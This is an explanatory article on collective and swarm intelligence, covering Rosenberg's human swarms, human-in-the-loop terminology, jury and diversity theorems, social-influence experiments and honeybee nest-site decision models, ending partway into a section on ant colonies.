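# Collective and Swarm Intelligence in AI: Human Swarms and the Claim That All Intelligence Is Collective

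## What swarm intelligence, collective intelligence and human in the loop mean

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems or act adaptively through what its members contribute and how they interact. Juries, markets, ant colonies and teams of software agents can all have it to different degrees. Swarm intelligence is collective intelligence that arises from many members reacting to local signals, with no central decision maker. The usual example is a column of ants on a scent trail, where each ant responds to the scent in front of it and none plans the route.

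Two recent proposals have stretched these ideas, and both depend on terms that others had already used for something else. In 2015 and 2016 Louis Rosenberg, founder of Unanimous AI, proposed connecting people over the internet to imitate a honeybee swarm, and described the result as an artificial intelligence with human beings inside it. Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023) argued in *All intelligence is collective intelligence* that every intelligence is collective, including that of a single human brain.

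### Intelligence, alone and in groups

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of intelligence. At a symposium in 1921, the psychologist Lewis Terman stressed abstract thinking, while his colleague Edward Thorndike stressed learning and the ability to give good responses to questions. Boucher, Hallin and colleagues (2023) recount this in *Key defining concepts* and add that psychologists now broadly treat adaptation to the environment as the core of intelligence. MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *What is collective intelligence?* defines it more simply as the ability to achieve a goal. Falandays and colleagues acknowledge the lack of agreement and proceed as if "we know it when we see it".

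A working definition of intelligence for comparing groups with individuals is success at tasks or, where nobody has set a task, behaviour that adapts to circumstances. This definition doesn't require consciousness or understanding, so a bee colony that reliably finds good nest sites is intelligent whether or not the colony is conscious.

The phrase "collective intelligence" seems to have first appeared in the nineteenth century, when a doctor, Robert Graves, applied it to the advance of medical knowledge and a political philosopher, John Pumroy, applied it to popular sovereignty. Researchers began studying collective intelligence in the 1970s, and their definitions set very different standards. Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff, writing about computer conferencing in 1978, required a group to decide at least as well as any single member. Thomas Malone and Michael Bernstein set a much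 lower standard in the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Handbook of Collective Intelligence*, requiring only that groups act together "in ways that seem intelligent".

*Collective intelligence as a public good* (Leonard and Levin, 2022) measures collective intelligence by taking what a group achieves, subtracting what its members could achieve on their own, and accounting for the resources that working together uses, such as attention and energy. A group can score zero, or below zero if its meetings make everyone perform worse. The measure leaves open whether "what its members could achieve on their own" refers to the average member or the best one. The choice affects the score because a group can easily do better than its average member but worse than its best.

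### Aggregation and interaction

A group can pool its judgments in two ways. One is aggregation, which means combining judgments that people made separately, for example by averaging or voting. Suppose ten people guess the weight of a 50-kilogram sack of potatoes, and each writes down a number without seeing anyone else's. Their guesses are 38, 42, 44, 47, 49, 51, 54, 57, 60 and 68 kilograms. The average guess is 51, which is off by one kilogram, while the individual guesses are off by an average of seven.

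Now suppose the same ten people can watch one another and revise their guesses. If the person who guessed 68 speaks first and with great confidence, and the other nine each move halfway towards 68, the average rises to 59.5, nearly ten kilograms too high. If instead the person who guessed 49 loads sacks for a living, and the other nine move halfway towards 49, the average is exactly 50. This is called interaction, where members see and respond to one another before they settle the group's answer. It can spread knowledge or spread a mistake, and you can't tell which has happened from the final number alone.

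Rosenberg's programme rests on this distinction. *Crowds vs Swarms, a comparison of intelligence* contrasts a "crowd", whose members give their input in isolation through polls, surveys or market transactions, with a "swarm", whose members form a closed loop and converge in real time. Definitions of collective intelligence also differ on whether members must interact. Falandays and colleagues define it as adaptive behaviour that groups achieve through the interactions of their members. Read strictly, that excludes the ten slips of paper and the most cited early case in the field, Francis Galton's 1907 report of a crowd that accurately estimated the weight of an ox. The broader definition at the head of this section includes both, because the obvious comparison for any interacting group is the plain average of what the same people would have said separately.

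### From robots to people to language models

The phrase "swarm intelligence" comes from robotics, where Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang used it in 1989 for groups of simple robots that complete a task together although no single robot is intelligent. Şahin (2005) writes in *Swarm Robotics* that Beni coined it as a "buzz word" and that it then drifted away from its origins because it was more useful to biologists who study social insects and to computer scientists who borrow insect behaviour to search for good solutions to hard problems.

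The computer scientists produced two well-known methods. In ant-colony optimisation, which Marco Dorigo, Vittorio Maniezzo and Alberto Colorni introduced in 1991, software "ants" build candidate solutions piece by piece, guided by numerical marks that act like a scent trail. In particle-swarm optimisation, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995, candidate solutions move through a space of possibilities, each pulled towards the best point it has found so far and the best point its neighbours have found. Once "swarm intelligence" had come to mean methods like these, the roboticists began calling their own work swarm robotics.

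*Swarm intelligence* (Dorigo and Birattari, 2007) gives what was by then the standard account of a swarm system. Many individuals, all of much the same kind, follow simple rules and use only local information, and the behaviour of the group organises itself as a result. The system's defining property is coordinated action "without the presence of a coordinator or of an external controller". Dorigo and Birattari also use "artificial swarm intelligence" to mean research on any man-made system of this type, whether robots or optimisation programs.

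Rosenberg gave that expression a new meaning. His *Human Swarms, a real-time method for collective intelligence* (2015) introduced UNUM, a platform on which groups of online users answered questions together in seconds, and called the process "social swarming". A year later, the platform was called UNU and the process Artificial Swarm Intelligence (ASI). In the version Rosenberg (2016) describes, participants all pull at once on a shared on-screen pointer, the puck, until it reaches one of several answers. "Human swarm" is the clearer name for such a group, since ASI more often stands for artificial superintelligence.

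A human swarm fits the 2007 account only partly. Its members are people, so they are neither simple nor much alike. Their information isn't local either, because everyone watches the same puck and a central server works out how it moves. Şahin wanted swarm robots to sense and communicate only locally because he thought coordination through a global channel was unlikely to work for very large groups, though he offered his criteria as yardsticks rather than a checklist. But as in that account, no one is in charge. The server adds up the pulls, and no participant or operator picks the answer. Most earlier work was inspired by how birds and fish move in flocks and schools. Rosenberg acknowledges departing from this and models human swarms on how honeybees decide on a new home.

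Language models changed the method again. *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) replaced the puck with text chat. In the study, 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar as a conversational swarm, a large group split into small chat groups, with AI agents passing arguments between them. In the latest work from the same company, the agent also contributes its own material. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) placed an agent in discussions among four or five baseball fans. The agent looked for gaps in what the group knew, searched the web unasked and posted what it found. It wrote 18% of the messages in the rooms it joined.

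Teams made up entirely of language-model agents are the extreme case. Many are not swarms in the older sense, because an orchestrator, a program that manages the other agents, coordinates them. They still have habits as groups, and *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites two examples. When Taubenfeld and colleagues assigned agents distinct political positions and let them debate, the agents drifted back towards the underlying model's leanings. Ashery and colleagues found that populations of interacting agents develop collective biases that no agent shows by itself.

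### Human in the loop

In most writing about AI, a human in the loop is a person who checks a machine. The Spanish government's open-data site, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a process in which the AI makes a suggestion and a person validates or corrects it before anything happens. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* also includes people who guide the system or make the final decision. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the term combines several older meanings: the operator who must prevent harm, from aviation; the officer who must authorise a consequential act, from the debate on autonomous weapons; and the person whose responses become training data, from machine learning.

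The phrase "human in the loop" covers too much. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that people use it both for an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and for a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. They propose sorting such cases by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made without the person, the person's role is constitutive, and the person is in the loop. If the decision is made anyway and the person can only stop or change it, the role is corrective, and the person is *on* the loop. For example, a computer that acts only after a human approves has a human in the loop, while a computer that acts unless a human objects within thirty seconds has a human on the loop, although the screen may look almost the same in both cases.

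Rosenberg's 2016 paper, subtitled "a Human-in-the-Loop Approach to A.I.", uses the phrase for a system in which people supply the judgments and software connects them. There is no machine judgment for them to check, and if they all log off, the puck stays in the middle of the screen. By Baum and Laux's test, the people are constitutive, but only as a group. Rosenberg describes a swarm of 90 users deciding what the top priority of the US Congress should be, and any one of them could have left without preventing an answer. Nobody is on the loop either, since no one outside the swarm has the job of catching a bad answer.

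This matters because "human in the loop" sounds reassuring. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that writers increasingly use the phrase to suggest safety without examining what the human does, much as companies use green language to suggest environmental virtue. For example, a Singularity University article on Rosenberg's technology goes from noting that the method keeps humans in the loop to describing superintelligent systems that inherently draw on human wisdom, values and morals. A human swarm does draw on human judgment, but it also draws on human errors and prejudices, and the label doesn't help readers tell them apart.

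### Two claims about groups

Rosenberg claims that people joined in a real-time feedback loop form an artificial intelligence that is better than its members. Rosenberg (2015), in *Human Swarming and the future of Collective Intelligence*, writes that social creatures in closed-loop systems outperform "the vast majority" of their members. Rosenberg (2016) makes the much stronger claim that the resulting intelligence "exceeds the capacity of the individual participants". In the potato example, the simple average of ten slips of paper beat eight of the ten guessers and tied with the other two without any feedback loop, so outperforming most members is not evidence for swarming in particular. Accuracy scores also cannot settle whether the connected group should be called an *artificial* intelligence or a human group with an unusual interface.

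Falandays and colleagues claim that all intelligence is collective. They argue that apparent individuals are groups too, since a brain is a group of cells that compete and cooperate, and they ask what "individual intelligence" would then refer to. The usual view, which they find in Malone and Bernstein, is that intelligence arises both in individual brains and in groups. Falandays and colleagues call their position pragmatic rather than metaphysical, and they do not object to speaking of individual intelligence where that is useful.

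The two claims disagree about whether a brain is itself a collective, though they sound similar. Rosenberg opens his 2016 paper by observing that AI researchers have mostly copied the brain, from the Perceptrons of the 1950s onwards, and that evolution has at least one other way of building high-level intelligence: "it is not neural – it is collective". Falandays and colleagues consider neural intelligence collective too. They place brains at the end of a continuum of collectives where the parts have come to depend on one another most.

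Rosenberg's contrast between neural and collective intelligence is hard to maintain given what he writes a few paragraphs later. Drawing on the biologist Thomas Seeley, he calls the decision-making of bee swarms and brains "remarkably similar", since in both a large population of simple units weighs noisy evidence and converges on a choice. If they are that similar, neural intelligence is also collective, and the difference is whether the units are cells or whole animals. It would then be as reasonable to call an ordinary artificial neural network collective as it is to call a human swarm collective.

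That would mean Rosenberg's human swarms are not a separate route to artificial intelligence, but it would not affect his claim about how well they perform. Whether forty people using a puck forecast better than the same forty answering a survey does not depend on anyone's view of what a brain is. Even if human swarms always forecast better, that would not support the claim by Falandays and colleagues that all intelligence is collective, since nobody disputes that forty people are a group.

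## Why a group can judge better than its members

Averaging alone turned the ten potato guesses into an estimate within a kilogram of the true weight. How much a group gains from simply combining its members' answers depends on whether it is voting between options, estimating a number or looking for a solution to a problem.

### Votes and shared evidence

The oldest result is a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose 25 jurors choose between two verdicts, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right whenever at least 13 jurors are, which happens about 85% of the time. With 101 jurors, the figure is about 98%, and Condorcet proved that it keeps rising towards certainty as the jury grows. The effect reverses when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, a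 majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the two conditions. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, above one half, and knowing that one voter is right must not change the odds that another is. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee the second condition, because jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar will mislead most of them at once. Shared concepts and methods, and even a hot courtroom, can have the same effect.

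Suppose all the jurors see the same evidence, which is sound in five trials out of six. Each juror is right 65% of the time when the evidence is sound and 35% of the time when it misleads, which still averages 60%, as before. But a jury of 25 now reaches the right verdict in about 79% of trials, compared with 85% when jurors judge independently. Adding jurors can't raise this above 83%, even with a million of them, because a huge jury is almost certain to be wrong whenever the evidence misleads. It therefore does worse than 25 independent jurors.

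When members differ in ability, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best member. If one member of a panel is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time, a majority vote among the five is right about 79% of the time, even if their errors are independent. That is better than the panel's average member but worse than its best. Supporting Rosenberg's claim that a swarm exceeds the capacity of its individual participants therefore requires comparing the swarm with its best participants, and a jury theorem can't provide that comparison.

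### Averages and correlated errors

Estimates of a number follow similar rules. Let each judge's error have variance σ² (the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean), and let the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average of n judgments is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The formula comes from adding up the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between pairs, each equal to rσ², and dividing by n². If r is zero, averaging 25 judges cuts the variance to one twenty-fifth of a single judge's. If r is 0.2, it cuts the variance only to 5.8/25, or 0.232, which about 4.3 independent judges would achieve. With the same correlation, a hundred judges are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and no number can match more than five, since the limit is 1/r. Halving the correlation to 0.1 makes 25 judges equivalent to about 7.4, so an organiser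 gains more by finding people who make different mistakes than by simply finding more people.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If people tend to guess ten kilograms too low, even a large crowd's average will be about ten kilograms too low. Most theoretical work assumes there is no such bias, as *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026) points out, but experiments suggest that people's estimates are typically biased.

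### The diversity prediction theorem

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus their diversity. Diversity here means the average squared distance of the guesses from the group's average. Scott Page, who studies complex systems, called this the "diversity prediction theorem", though statisticians already knew the identity in another form.

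To prove this, let θ be the truth, c the group's average guess and x one member's guess, so x − θ = (x − c) + (c − θ). Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives the average individual error on the left. The right side is diversity plus the group's error, (c − θ)², because the cross term contains the average of x − c, which is zero.

The potato guesses show what the identity can and can't explain. All figures are in squared kilograms:

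| | Average individual error | Diversity | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate guesses | 74.40 | 73.40 | 1.00 |
| Nine move halfway to the loud guesser's 68 | 108.60 | 18.35 | 90.25 |
| Nine move halfway to the sack loader's 49 | 18.35 | 18.35 | 0.00 |

Diversity falls by the same amount in both cases of influence, but the group gets worse in one and better in the other because the individual errors change differently. So a loss of diversity alone is not evidence that a group has become less accurate.

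The theorem guarantees only that the squared error of the average never exceeds the average squared error of the members. This holds for any list of numbers, whether or not the people who guessed them are independent. It does not show that adding diversity helps. An eleventh person who guessed 500 kilograms would make the group far more diverse but drag its average up to 92.

### When people see one another's answers

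James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) made independence one of four conditions for a wise crowd. The others, as *Human Swarm Problem Solving* lists them, are diverse opinions, decentralised work and an effective way of combining the contributions. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested independence in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Everyone sat in a separate cubicle, answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everybody's guesses for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

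The students did not discuss their guesses or try to persuade one another, and status played no part. Even so, seeing others' guesses sharply reduced the diversity of the guesses without significantly reducing the group's error. The guesses shifted so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range, which made the group a poorer guide for an outsider. The students also became more confident.

"Undermine" is a strong word for these results. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average, and Simon Farrell's 2011 reanalysis confirmed that the students had. But because their estimates were less spread out, an outsider would have had less reason to be cautious about them.

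In the Zurich data, the group's accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of average. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre. The mean of the first guesses was 2,644, because a few people were wrong by orders of magnitude, while the geometric mean, which is less affected by such outliers, was 132. Across all the questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess only 21% of the time, compared with 77% for the geometric mean. The theorem's guarantee still holds for the ordinary mean, because a few very large errors inflate the average squared error, but it is of little use when about four guesses in five are better than the group's.

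In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that influence could also improve the group's answer. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes their experiment, in which 1,360 participants estimated things like the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal. Of these, 320 worked alone as controls, and the rest were in networks of 40 people. In some networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, and in others one person had far more connections than anyone else. Each participant answered three times, and those in networks saw their neighbours' average answer between rounds.

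In the equal networks, the spread of the guesses fell by 43%, individual error by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. The control groups' means didn't improve. The equal networks' means improved because people whose first guesses were bad revised them more than people whose first guesses were good, even allowing for how far each person's guess was from their neighbours' guesses. The accurate people therefore had more influence on the average, although nobody knew who they were. In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person's first guess. When it lay in the direction of the truth, the error of the group's mean fell by 43%, and when it lay in the other direction, the error rose by 19%.

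Other experiments have not reliably reproduced the gain in the equal networks. A second experiment in Becker's dissertation, on financial forecasts, found no improvement in the group's mean. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, then ran a preregistered experiment with 4,000 people in 200 groups of 20. Half the groups exchanged only numbers and half talked in a chatroom for three minutes. The group's mean improved in 45% of the trials with numbers and 54% of those with chat, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 50%.

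In the chat groups, discussion helped more often when most members' initial guesses were on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. Chat improved the mean in 69% of those trials, compared with 40% of trials in which most guesses were on the other side. This seems to be because conversation gives extra weight to whoever talks most, and talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. Giving a talkative member more influence is then close to giving it to a random member, who is more likely to pull the mean toward the truth if most members are on the truth's side. Chat should therefore help with the Swiss population question, where the mean was in the thousands and both the truth and most of the guesses were far below it.

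Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reached a compatible result by reanalysing four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence made the group more accurate when the first guesses had a long tail of very large numbers, and evenly spread influence worked better when they didn't. This finding is more useful in practice because an organiser can look at the shape of the first guesses without knowing the truth, whereas counting the members whose guesses fall on the same side of the mean as the truth requires knowing it. Similar tasks also tend to produce similar shapes.

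Discussion lets people share reasons, which they can't do by exchanging only numbers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that one minute of talk in small groups improved on independent judgments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites this result to support its use of small groups. Becker notes, however, that the 2018 study didn't compare the talking groups with groups that exchanged written numbers. In simulations reported in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, plain averaging beat discussion when members were about equally skilled. Discussion did better in the long run when skills were mixed, because the group had time to learn whom to follow, unlike a group of strangers answering one question.

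### Answers that people recognise when they see them

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Few people quickly find a one-word anagram of "carthorse", but once somebody suggests "orchestra", everyone else can easily confirm that it is right.

Suppose each person has a 30% chance of solving such a problem alone. The chance that all five members of a group fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one of them succeeds 83% of the time. If they talk, and the others accept the solution when they hear it, the group succeeds just as often. If they vote without talking, at least three of the five must have found the solution independently, which happens 16% of the time. The gap widens with 25 people, when at least one person solves the problem in more than 99.9% of cases and a majority does so in about 2%.

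This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of discussion over voting. When wrong answers are scattered, the right answer may win a vote without a majority, and in a real discussion, a shy member who has solved the problem may keep quiet or a confident colleague may change the solver's mind. Even so, discussion can beat a vote by a wide margin without any special swarm effect, because one person knows the answer and the others can recognize that it is right.

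*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) treats collective problem-solving and crowd estimation as separate fields of study, and the two do work differently. When a crowd estimates a number, guesses that are too high can offset guesses that are too low, but adding people doesn't remove a bias the whole crowd shares. Bad solutions to a puzzle can't be averaged into a good one, so a larger group helps by raising the chance that someone finds the best solution. However, in a model by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, groups that share their findings very efficiently tend to copy an early, mediocre solution and stop looking.

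Forecasts fall somewhere between the two. Nobody can verify on Friday who will win on Saturday, but everyone can recognise that a goalkeeper's broken wrist matters. If one member of a chat group knows about the injury and the others don't, the group's forecast after talking will probably be better than a poll of the same people beforehand. A fair test of a conversational swarm therefore compares it with an ordinary group chat as well as a vote.

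### Whether diversity beats ability

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim that a team of problem solvers picked at random can outperform a team of the best individual performers. Their main evidence was a simulation in which problem solvers search for a high value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step lengths, say 3, 7 and 11. It looks 3 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 7, then 11, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. Its ability is the average value it reaches from all possible starting points.

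The solvers in a team take turns. When one gets stuck, the next continues from there, until nobody can find a higher value. Teams of ten random solvers finished roughly two points higher than teams of the ten best. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths and so got stuck in the same places, where a weaker solver with different steps could still move on. Solvers can also recognise a better answer without being persuaded, because each can read the value of any position.

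Hong and Page added a theorem that a sufficiently large random team will outperform an equally large team of the best solvers if the pool of candidates is large enough. It assumes that no solver ever makes matters worse, that no solver always finds the best point, and that for every other point, at least one kind of solver can find a better one.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). A large enough pool contains many copies of the single best solver, so the theorem's "best" team is one solver repeated, and it does no better than that solver alone. The random team is large enough to include every kind of solver, and the theorem assumes that such a team never gets stuck short of the best point. In her reading, the theorem adds little to its assumptions, and it also needed an extra condition to be true. She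 argued that the simulation showed a benefit of randomness, not diversity, and that neither supported conclusions about teams of people.

Her criticism of the theorem is hard to answer. The theorem is valid once repaired, but a real hiring committee does not choose between clones of one candidate and a team that cannot fail. The simulation has held up better. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the random teams' success, because a random draw is one way to get solvers whose steps differ.

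Also in 2019, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found a more serious limit. On Hong and Page's ring, the value of one point doesn't help predict the value of the next, so a skilled solver has no structure to exploit, and a solver that does well on one ring has little advantage on another. When Grim and colleagues made the values vary more smoothly, skill carried over from one problem to the next, and teams of the best performers could beat the random teams.

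## How bees, ants and fish decide as groups

Unlike Hong and Page's simulated problem solvers, honeybees looking for a home are a real group that has to search, compare options and settle on one. Biologists have watched them closely enough to work out most of the rules they follow, and Rosenberg modelled human swarms on the bees.

### From the first scout to take-off

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen and about half the workers, up to 10,000 bees, leave the hive and hang in a cluster from a nearby branch. Most keep still to save energy while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes what happens next, building on the zoologist Martin Lindauer's observations in Munich in the 1950s.

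A scout that finds a cavity inspects it. Bees like more than 20 litres of space and a small entrance several metres off the ground. Back at the cluster, the scout performs a waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and the duration of the run gives the distance. She repeats the circuit more times for a better site. Her first dance may have 100 circuits or more for an excellent site and about a dozen for a mediocre one.

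Honey bee scouts vary widely in how many waggle runs they dance for the same nest site. Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, filmed two swarms whose scouts were advertising a 40-litre box and a 15-litre box at the same time. Dances for the large box averaged 37.5 waggle runs in one swarm and 34.8 in the other, compared with 14.2 and 13.3 for the small box. But the standard deviations were nearly as large as the averages, so judging a box from a single dance would often have been misleading.

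The swarm copes with this because a bee that follows a dance flies to the site, inspects it herself and dances for it only if she also finds it good enough. One scout's mistake can therefore send others on a wasted trip, but it doesn't automatically make them support the site.

Scouts also dance less over time. Each time a scout returns from revisiting her site, she dances about 15 fewer circuits than the time before. A scout who starts at 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one who starts at 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total circuits. After a scout finishes dancing for a site, she stops dancing altogether about 80% of the time. Much of the agreement in a swarm therefore arises because supporters of poor sites stop dancing and newcomers join the better site.

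Scouts also stop one another from dancing. In 2001 Seeley and Buhrman noticed that when scouts flocked to one box, support for the others did not grow, and they suspected that dancers were competing for an audience. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, found that scouts inhibit dancers directly with a stop signal, in which a scout butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. Dancers usually ignore a single signal, but the more they receive, the more likely they are to quit.

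To find out which scouts were stopping which dancers, Seeley and colleagues gave two swarms, one at a time, a choice between two identical boxes and marked the visitors to each box with pink or yellow paint. While the swarms were undecided, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and only 24 from scouts of their own. This is cross-inhibition, in which supporters of one option suppress support for another. After the swarms had decided, dancers received similar numbers from both groups, 185 from scouts of the other box and 210 from scouts of their own. These signals shut down dancing in general and probably helped get all the scouts back to the cluster before departure.

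A quorum of scouts at one site triggers the swarm's departure, whether or not the dancers agree. Once about 15 scouts are at a cavity at the same time, which means roughly 150 are visiting it overall, they return to the cluster and start "piping", a high-pitched vibration that prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles. Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe a test in which they put five identical boxes side by side, so that scouts spread out and no box filled up quickly. The four swarms tested took an average of 442 minutes to take off, compared with 196 minutes when there was one box.

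Warming up usually takes an hour or more, which gives the remaining disagreement among the scouts time to die down. Some swarms took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for different sites, but they couldn't fly away and had to settle again.

### When two sites are equally good

Two equally good sites are awkward for this process, since neither attracts stronger dancing. Seeley and colleagues wrote equations to work out what stop signals do in that case, and Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed them further. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of scouts committed to sites 1 and 2, and u the share committed to neither. Then

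dx₁/dt = γ₁u + ρ₁ux₁ − α₁x₁ − β₂x₁x₂

dx₂/dt = γ₂u + ρ₂ux₂ − α₂x₂ − β₁x₁x₂

u = 1 − x₁ − x₂.

The left side of each of the first two equations is how fast support for a site changes. The first term on the right is discovery, in which uncommitted scouts find the site on their own at rate γ. The second is recruitment by dancing, at rate ρ, which needs a supporter and an uncommitted scout. The third is abandonment, at rate α. The last is cross-inhibition, in which supporters of the two sites meet and one turns the other back into an uncommitted scout. Supporters of site 2 do this to supporters of site 1 at rate β₂, and the reverse happens at rate β₁.

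Pais and colleagues tie the rates to the value v of a site. Discovery and recruitment both equal v, abandonment equals 1/v, and β is the same for both sites. If the sites are equally good, subtracting the second equation from the first makes the discovery and stop-signal terms cancel. What remains is the speed at which one site's lead, x₁ − x₂, changes:

(vu − 1/v) × (x₁ − x₂).

A small lead therefore grows if u is greater than 1/v² and shrinks if u is smaller. Stop signals don't appear in this expression, but they decide the outcome by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool. Without enough uncommitted scouts to recruit, the site that happens to be ahead can't replace the supporters it loses.

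Suppose both sites have a value of 3. The share of uncommitted scouts must then exceed 1/9, or about 11%, for the tie to break. Solving the equations for an exact tie gives:

| Stop-signal rate β | Committed to each site | Uncommitted | A small lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.2% | 3.6% | shrinks |
| 1 | 45.9% | 8.3% | shrinks |
| 1.69 | 44.4% | 11.1% | neither grows nor shrinks |
| 3 | 42.1% | 15.8% | grows |

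Substituting x₁ = x₂ and u = 1/v² into either equation gives a critical rate of 4v³/(v² − 1)² for any v above 1. When β is 3, the swarm leaves the tie and settles with about 74% of scouts at one site, 15% at the other and 11% uncommitted. Which site wins is random, but the bees lose nothing because the sites are equally good.

If the two sites have a value of only 2, the critical rate rises to 3.56, and the same β of 3 leaves the swarm deadlocked with 23% of its scouts uncommitted. Pais and colleagues argue that this deadlock is useful because a swarm with two poor options does better to wait. In their simulation, the swarm stayed deadlocked until scouts discovered a better third site, which the swarm then chose. If scouts find nothing better, the bees could break the deadlock by stopping one another more often, but it is unknown whether real swarms do this.

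When the sites differ in value, strong stop-signalling (a high β) can make the worse site a stable outcome too, so that a swarm with an unlucky start ends up there. In *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016) showed that with the rates Pais and colleagues chose, a swarm in the model can't break a tie among three or more equal sites. They fixed this by letting dancing and stop-signalling vary together, separately from discovery and abandonment, but a large enough number of equal sites still prevents a decision. Real scouts often report a dozen sites, though these are seldom equally good.

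The evidence for the deadlock result is also less direct than the evidence for the stop signals. Seeley and colleagues observed that scouts mostly stop dancers for rival sites, and their equations imply that a swarm whose scouts stopped dancers indiscriminately would stay deadlocked. They didn't block stop signals in a real swarm to see whether it would get stuck.

### Where "more than 80% of the time" comes from

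Rosenberg writes that honeybees "arrive at optimal decision more than 80% of the time" and cites Seeley's 2010 book *Honeybee Democracy*. The figure almost certainly comes from an experiment that Seeley and Buhrman published in 2001. They tested five swarms, and four chose the best box.

The trials took place on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which is nearly treeless and so offers bees few natural cavities. Each swarm could choose from five boxes. Four held 15 litres, which bees accept if they find nothing better, and one held 40 litres. The large box was in a different location in each trial, and the people counting bees didn't know which box it was. In the first trial, scouts found the large box last, nearly four hours after they found one of the small ones, but the swarm still chose it. In the fourth trial, scouts found the large box but, for reasons nobody could identify, hardly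 danced for it, and the swarm chose a small one.

These results are good evidence that swarms don't choose at random, but poor evidence for any particular success rate. A swarm choosing at random would pick the large box one time in five, and the probability of exactly four successes in five trials would be 0.0064. The observed rate of four out of five is exactly 80%, not more, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. Swarms that chose correctly only half the time would do at least this well in 19% of such experiments. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 60 swarms.

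"Optimal" is too strong as well, because Seeley and Buhrman ranked the boxes by what bees had preferred in earlier trials. They acknowledged that a proper test would measure how well colonies survive and reproduce in each kind of box. The success rate must also depend on how much the boxes differ. Forty litres is clearly more than fifteen, and a swarm choosing between 40 and 35 litres would presumably do worse.

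For Rosenberg's purposes, the experiment's biggest gap is that it didn't test how often a single scout who had visited all five boxes would prefer the large one. Scouts danced nearly three times as much for a 40-litre box as for a 15-litre one, so on average individual bees could already tell them apart. The swarm's main advantage may be that hundreds of scouts can search far more ground than one can. That doesn't show that a swarm judges better than its best-informed member.

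Later descriptions have made the result sound firmer. Seeley, Visscher and Passino write that "nearly all" the swarms chose the excellent box, though they also give the count. List and colleagues (2009) cite the same five swarms when they call it a "striking empirical fact" that bees usually choose the best site. Two older experiments had similar results. Lindauer found that a swarm favoured a sheltered hive over an exposed one, and changed its preference when he moved the shelter. Seeley found in 1977 that a swarm preferred a 25-litre box to a 5-litre one. Both experiments offered only two options, which were very different from each other.

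### When colonies beat single ants, and when they don't

A single ant can choose a nest, so researchers can compare its choices with those of a colony. In 2013 Takao Sasaki and colleagues did this with *Temnothorax*, a genus of tiny ants whose colonies readily change nests in the laboratory. They gave colonies and isolated workers the same choice between two nests and varied how much better one was than the other. Colonies chose the better nest more often than single ants when the difference was small, but less often when it was large.

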